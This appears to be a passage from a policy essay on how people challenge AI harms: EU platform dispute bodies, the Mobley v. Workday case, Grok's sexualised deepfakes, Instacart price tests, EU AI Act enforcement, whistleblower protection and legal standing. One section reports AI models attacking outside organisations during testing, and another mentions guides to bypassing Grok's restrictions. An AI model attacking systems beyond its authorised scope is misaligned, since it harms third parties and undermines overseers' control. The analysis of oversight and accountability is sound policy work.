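Social media users in the European Union have had some success with a cheaper procedure. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the Digital Services Act requires it to tell the user what it did, why, and whether it used automated tools. The user then knows immediately that there is a decision to dispute and who made it. She can complain to the platform and also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national authority. Using this body costs her little or nothing because the platform pays its fees, and she should normally have a decision within 90 days.

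According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They reversed the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, had made more than 1,500 decisions by August 2025 and found for the user in over three-quarters of them. It made some of those decisions by default because the platform had not sent it the disputed post, so that share partly reflects how well platforms cooperate. As with the insurers, neither figure applies to the posts that nobody disputes.

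The main weakness is that the bodies' decisions are not binding. Platforms must deal with the bodies in good faith, but a user whose platform ignores a decision would have to go to court. The number of disputes is also tiny compared with the many millions of posts that platforms remove or restrict.

The same design would help the rejected applicant with her early difficulties. She would know whom to blame and how to claim if an email named the hiring tool and linked to an independent reviewer paid by the employer. The design would help less with the remedy, because a platform can restore a post in seconds but an employer may already have filled the job.

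### *Mobley v. Workday*

Job applicants in the United States have used a lawsuit to find others in the same position. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and the company answered that it only supplied software and employers made the decisions. In 2024 the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, so the applicants did not have to sue hundreds of employers separately.

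In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), provisionally allowed Mobley and four other applicants over 40 to pursue their age discrimination claims on behalf of a larger group. The court then authorised a notice to people who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were at least 40 at the time. They had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. Applicants who had seen only rejection emails could now learn that software might have played a part and join a case that lawyers were already running.

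More than 15,000 people joined the lawsuit against Workday, far more than New York City's two complaints but probably a small share of those who could have joined. If one million people were eligible, it would be 1.5%. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Columbus' BIN 1230, reports that in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of wider classes of applicants, including Black applicants. An American class action for damages normally includes all class members unless they opt out, so it would cover people who never open the notice.

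Workday has tried to stop the case at several points. In July 2026 the judge refused to let it appeal immediately against the ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed classes and break up the group of 15,000. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

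- To belong to the group, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI, and the company says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority.
- The case concerns three features that two different companies built and trained on different data. Each employer decides whether to switch them on.
- Applicants described the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not.
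- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear them on 9 March 2027. The comparison of employers makes it hard to infer from a rejection that AI caused it. But it doesn't show that the tools are fair, because a rejection email looks the same to an applicant whether or not software ranked her. Only records of the scores and the applicants' ages could show whether the tools are fair.

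The original ruling also allowed for Workday's latest request. Bloomberg Government reported in 2025 that Judge Lin thought common evidence could show whether the system disadvantages people over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. She left Workday free to argue, after the parties had exchanged evidence, that the applicants' situations were too different.

Almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. But the applicants have obtained a list of the employers that used certain AI features, and thousands of people have a claim they would probably never have brought alone.

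### What helps a challenge succeed

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) compared the Workday case with 42 other challenges to AI and similar systems. They searched an incident database, earlier studies and news reports for cases in which people had made a specific demand of a company or public body, then traced how each organisation responded and what changed.

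Organisations under challenge often denied responsibility. After its chatbot gave a customer the wrong information about fares, Air Canada claimed that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Others withheld evidence or tried to keep challengers out of court. UnitedHealth tried to limit what patients' families could find out about its algorithm. Arkansas officials argued, unsuccessfully, that disabled people whose home care they had cut had to use the state's own appeals procedure before going to court.

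Several of the 43 disputes ended in the same year they began, including these four:

- British students overturned the grades that an algorithm had given them when the pandemic cancelled their exams.
- Hospital staff at Stanford protested against an algorithm that had put few junior doctors in the first group for COVID-19 vaccines.
- An American eating disorder charity withdrew a chatbot that gave harmful advice.
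- A South Korean company withdrew its chatbot Lee-Luda.

In all four cases, the harm was immediate, everyone knew who was responsible, and the organisation had an easy alternative, such as grades from the students' own teachers. A biased hiring tool has none of these features. Pi and colleagues note that the alleged harm in the Workday case is spread over thousands of applicants and many employers.

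Publicity and allies helped in many cases but could not make up for the lack of an authority able to enforce the law. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books obtained a settlement because American copyright law applied and a court could enforce it. Clearview AI, by contrast, has largely avoided paying its European fines.

The study suggests what tends to help challenges succeed, but it cannot show how often they do. The researchers looked for cases that had reached the press, the courts or a database, so they would have missed complaints that companies quietly settled or ignored. They also identified the helpful conditions after they knew how the cases had turned out, and nobody has yet used those conditions to predict the result of a new case.

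Some of the most useful evidence comes from long disputes over care for disabled people, in which individuals got relief well before the system changed. Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments with an algorithm that decided how many hours of home care people received, and nearly half of them lost a substantial number of hours. The state adjusted individual cases and paid some people what they had lost, but it resisted an audit of the algorithm. The dispute lasted seven years, and the state gave up the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry.

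In Idaho, people whose care budgets had fallen asked to see the formula, and the state said that it was a trade secret. Their lawyers switched from trying to prove the formula inaccurate to arguing that the state had denied their clients a fair chance to dispute the cuts, which they could show without seeing the formula. The argument succeeded, and a 2017 settlement required the state to replace the system. The state had still not fully done so in 2026, 14 years after the dispute began.

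## Harms that individual users cannot see

Disabled people in Idaho knew that the state had cut their care budgets, even though they couldn't see the formula. User complaints help much less with three other kinds of harm. An AI system can hurt people who have never used it. It can harm millions of people so slightly that nobody objects. And the most capable models could cause a disaster so rare and large that the first complaint would come too late.

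### People who never used the system

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the victims, and says that ordinary photos posted online were enough. The users who made these images got what they had asked for, so they had no reason to complain. xAI, which makes Grok, might have considered the feature a success if it had judged it by users' ratings.

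*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of Grok's images showed child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this number from a sample of the images, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

A woman could discover an AI-generated intimate image of herself if someone posted it under her own photo, but she might never know if a colleague made one privately. If she found out, she could report the image to X, which EU law requires to have a procedure for reporting illegal content. Since May 2026, platforms in the United States have had to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. But the victim has to find each image herself, and a user can make another in seconds.

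A victim could also sue. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If Asato wins, one victim's lawsuit could protect many others. A survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that Grok used photos of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). Musk has denied knowing of any "naked underage images" that Grok produced.

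xAI puts the responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case, according to *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). People who make such images deserve to face the law, but xAI decides what its product will agree to make. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

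### How quickly the authorities acted

| Authority | First formal step | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January 2026 | Restored access within weeks |
| Ofcom (UK) | Opened an investigation into X in January 2026 | Published an update in October |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026 | Investigation still open in early December |
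| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | Sued X and SpaceX in November 2026 | Cases have only just begun |

Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Two American states sued X and SpaceX ten months after the international uproar over Grok's sexualized images, according to Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026). SpaceX is a defendant because it now owns xAI. The attorneys general argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

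xAI announced restrictions on Grok's image generation in January, so publicity and the threat of penalties may have worked faster than any formal decision. But nobody outside the company was making sure that the restrictions held. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were also publicly available.

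Ofcom has said it finds it hard to act quickly because it must go to court to have a service blocked, and even a temporary order requires nearly as much evidence as a permanent one. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, suggested in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the regulator could have a new power to make a company take temporary measures in urgent cases. The letter concerned online services in general, but such a power would suit a case like Grok, where each week of investigation could mean thousands more images. The power would need limits, because a regulator acting on early evidence will sometimes be wrong.

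The European Commission should have had an earlier warning, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own services every year. But Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one of them called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Part of the problem was therefore that X decided what to examine. The new ban on AI that produces such images gives authorities a clearer rule to enforce, but Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or better enforcement of the rules it already had.

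Authorities can act faster when a company cooperates. Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training AI on information that an AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. X confirmed that it had paused the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). These people probably did not know that Grok Bot had collected anything about them, so they could hardly have asked X to stop.

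### Small harms spread over many people

A pricing tool that overcharges five million customers by €2 each a year takes €10 million a year from them. Few customers would notice the loss, and even those who did would have little reason to spend an afternoon trying to recover €2. The victims of the Grok images, by contrast, suffered serious harm that was obvious once they found the images.

Consumer groups can sometimes show what individual customers miss. In 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, two American non-profits, asked more than 400 volunteers to look up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. Instacart's AI pricing software let shops test different prices, and some volunteers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did for the same item. To each volunteer, the price looked ordinary. Instacart ended the tests in December 2025, soon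 after the groups published their results.

Whether the tests harmed anyone is debatable, since some shoppers paid less than they otherwise would have. Instacart also said it had not used personal data to set the prices. The volunteers proved only that prices differed, while a regulator with the sales records could have calculated who paid more and by how much. But the volunteers needed no legal powers, because anyone can open Instacart and look up a price. Nobody could check insurance premiums this way when software sets them after a long application.

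Some harms leave no individual with a loss to claim. If a popular chatbot slightly favoured one party in its answers about an election, each voter could reasonably say it had made no difference to them, although it might have changed the result. For this reason, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate, but X's silence about Grok shows how easily such an assessment can miss the relevant product.

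### Rare and very large harms

Complaints can only show what has already happened. If a model had a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, it would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A decade without complaints would therefore be very weak evidence that the risk was acceptable.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this concern less theoretical. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that its model had attacked three organisations during testing. These organisations were not using the models, and the models were not serving customers who might have noticed a fault.

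Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, and the European Commission was in talks with them by 31 July, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

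In November the Commission asked for more. As Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, as reports had suggested.

The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, although Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months is quick for a data protection complaint but slow for an industry in which a company can release several new models in that time.

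The Commission may also lack the legal power to punish the companies. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as the first big question about the law's scope. The Commission's best argument for jurisdiction is probably Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess dangers arising from their "development" as well as their sale and use. A court would have to decide which provision prevails. If the exemption does, the Commission's powers would begin only after the stage at which these incidents occurred.

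### What companies declare, and what a regulator could check

The Commission began its November list of questions by asking the companies how many incidents there had been, which shows how much it depends on them for information. Three campaign and research groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that month that the whole system depends on companies in this way. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell were among those who joined them. In Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify these declarations.

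Under the EU AI Act, a company first declares whether the strictest rules apply to its model. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company counts the calculations and notifies the Commission. It then tests its own model, assesses the risks and reports any serious incidents.

A regulator could check the number of calculations without relying on the company's own count. Suppose a data centre's records show that a company used 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second and running at 40% of capacity. Then:

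10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ calculations

A company with those records could not plausibly declare a tenth of that amount for the same training run. It could still say it had divided the work between several models, and the regulator would need the company's internal records to check. The other declarations have similar gaps.

| What the company declares | What a regulator could check itself | What would remain difficult |
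|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Data centre records, chip purchases and electricity use | Which model the computing power went into |
| Results of safety tests | Repeat the tests on the same model | Whether the company left out unfavourable tests |
| Number of incidents | Company logs, and reports from organisations that were attacked | Incidents that nobody noticed or recorded |
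| Improvements since an incident | Test the new safeguards | Whether staff follow the rules under pressure |

The Commission already has the legal power to do much of this for models on the market. The letter is therefore mainly a case for spending money and using those powers, including fines and withdrawal from the market. The people who wrote it campaign for stricter AI rules, but their central point is hard to dispute after X's reports on its own risks. The AI Office was due to add 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Before its new powers took effect in August, the EU had spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company agreed to share in June, according to The Next Web.

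### Insiders

Employees can tell a regulator which logs to ask for and which test results the company left out. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true.

Whistleblowers can go straight to an authority without telling their employer first. If the employer then dismisses them and they challenge the dismissal, the employer must prove that it had other, justified reasons. A national authority normally has to acknowledge a report within seven days and say within three months, or six in justified cases, what it has done or plans to do. Whistleblowers therefore have a firmer right to an answer than affected people who complain under Article 85. Going to the press is riskier, because the directive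 generally protects it only if an earlier report led to no proper action, the danger to the public is imminent, or reporting to an authority would be pointless or invite retaliation.

The AI Office's reporting channel lets people send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Anonymity matters because only a few employees may know about a particular test. But anonymity makes a report harder to check, and a company may still work out from the details who sent it.

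The protection covers breaches of the law, so a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but legal has a weaker claim to it. An engineer in San Francisco can write to Brussels but would probably have to challenge a dismissal under American law. Since January 2026, California has protected staff who work on the most serious AI risks if they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company.

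A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult these cases can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job.

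Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has good reason to control information that could help someone steal or misuse a model, and a safety researcher can break a sensible rule. But the three also wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Those communications could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because other employees cannot see the evidence either and may keep quiet.

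METR is a private organisation, so neither the European nor the Californian rules clearly protect an employee who gives it information. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the bodies that employees may safely contact, and set conditions on what employees can share. Employees would then know whether they were protected before talking to an evaluator, and a company would find it harder to treat an ordinary conversation about safety as a leak.

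### Whether these harms need regulators alone

There are strong reasons to let regulators inspect the most capable AI models and order changes to them. Members of the public cannot examine a model or force a company to withdraw it, and they have suffered no loss before a disaster happens. Publishing a model's weaknesses could also help criminals exploit them. Many people would therefore leave the risks of these models entirely to regulators, but these are weak reasons to keep everyone else uninformed.

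Outsiders did much of the checking in the Grok case. Campaigners estimated the number of images and journalists tested xAI's promises, while official investigations continued for months. Regulators also face political pressure. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the American government to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July 2026. A regulator would find it harder to drop a case quietly if the public knew what the case was about.

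A company or regulator could disclose that an incident had happened, who was affected and whether an outside body had checked the fix, without explaining how to repeat the incident. California's frontier AI law is a step towards such disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and lets both companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. But only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law.

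It is harder to decide who should have standing, the right to bring a case to court. The organisations that the models broke into can sue for their losses, and so can a woman whose photo someone altered with Grok. But American federal courts require an injury that has happened or is imminent, so someone worried about a future disaster would normally lack standing.

Environmental law has a partial solution. Under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that the EU has joined, recognised environmental groups can challenge some decisions and failures to act by public authorities even if the groups have not been harmed themselves. A similar right for AI would let an approved group ask a court whether the AI Office had ignored serious evidence about a model. Judges can decide whether an authority considered the evidence and gave proper reasons, although they are badly placed to decide whether a model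 is too dangerous to sell. The right would need to be narrow, because each case would take time that the AI Office's small staff needs for inspections.
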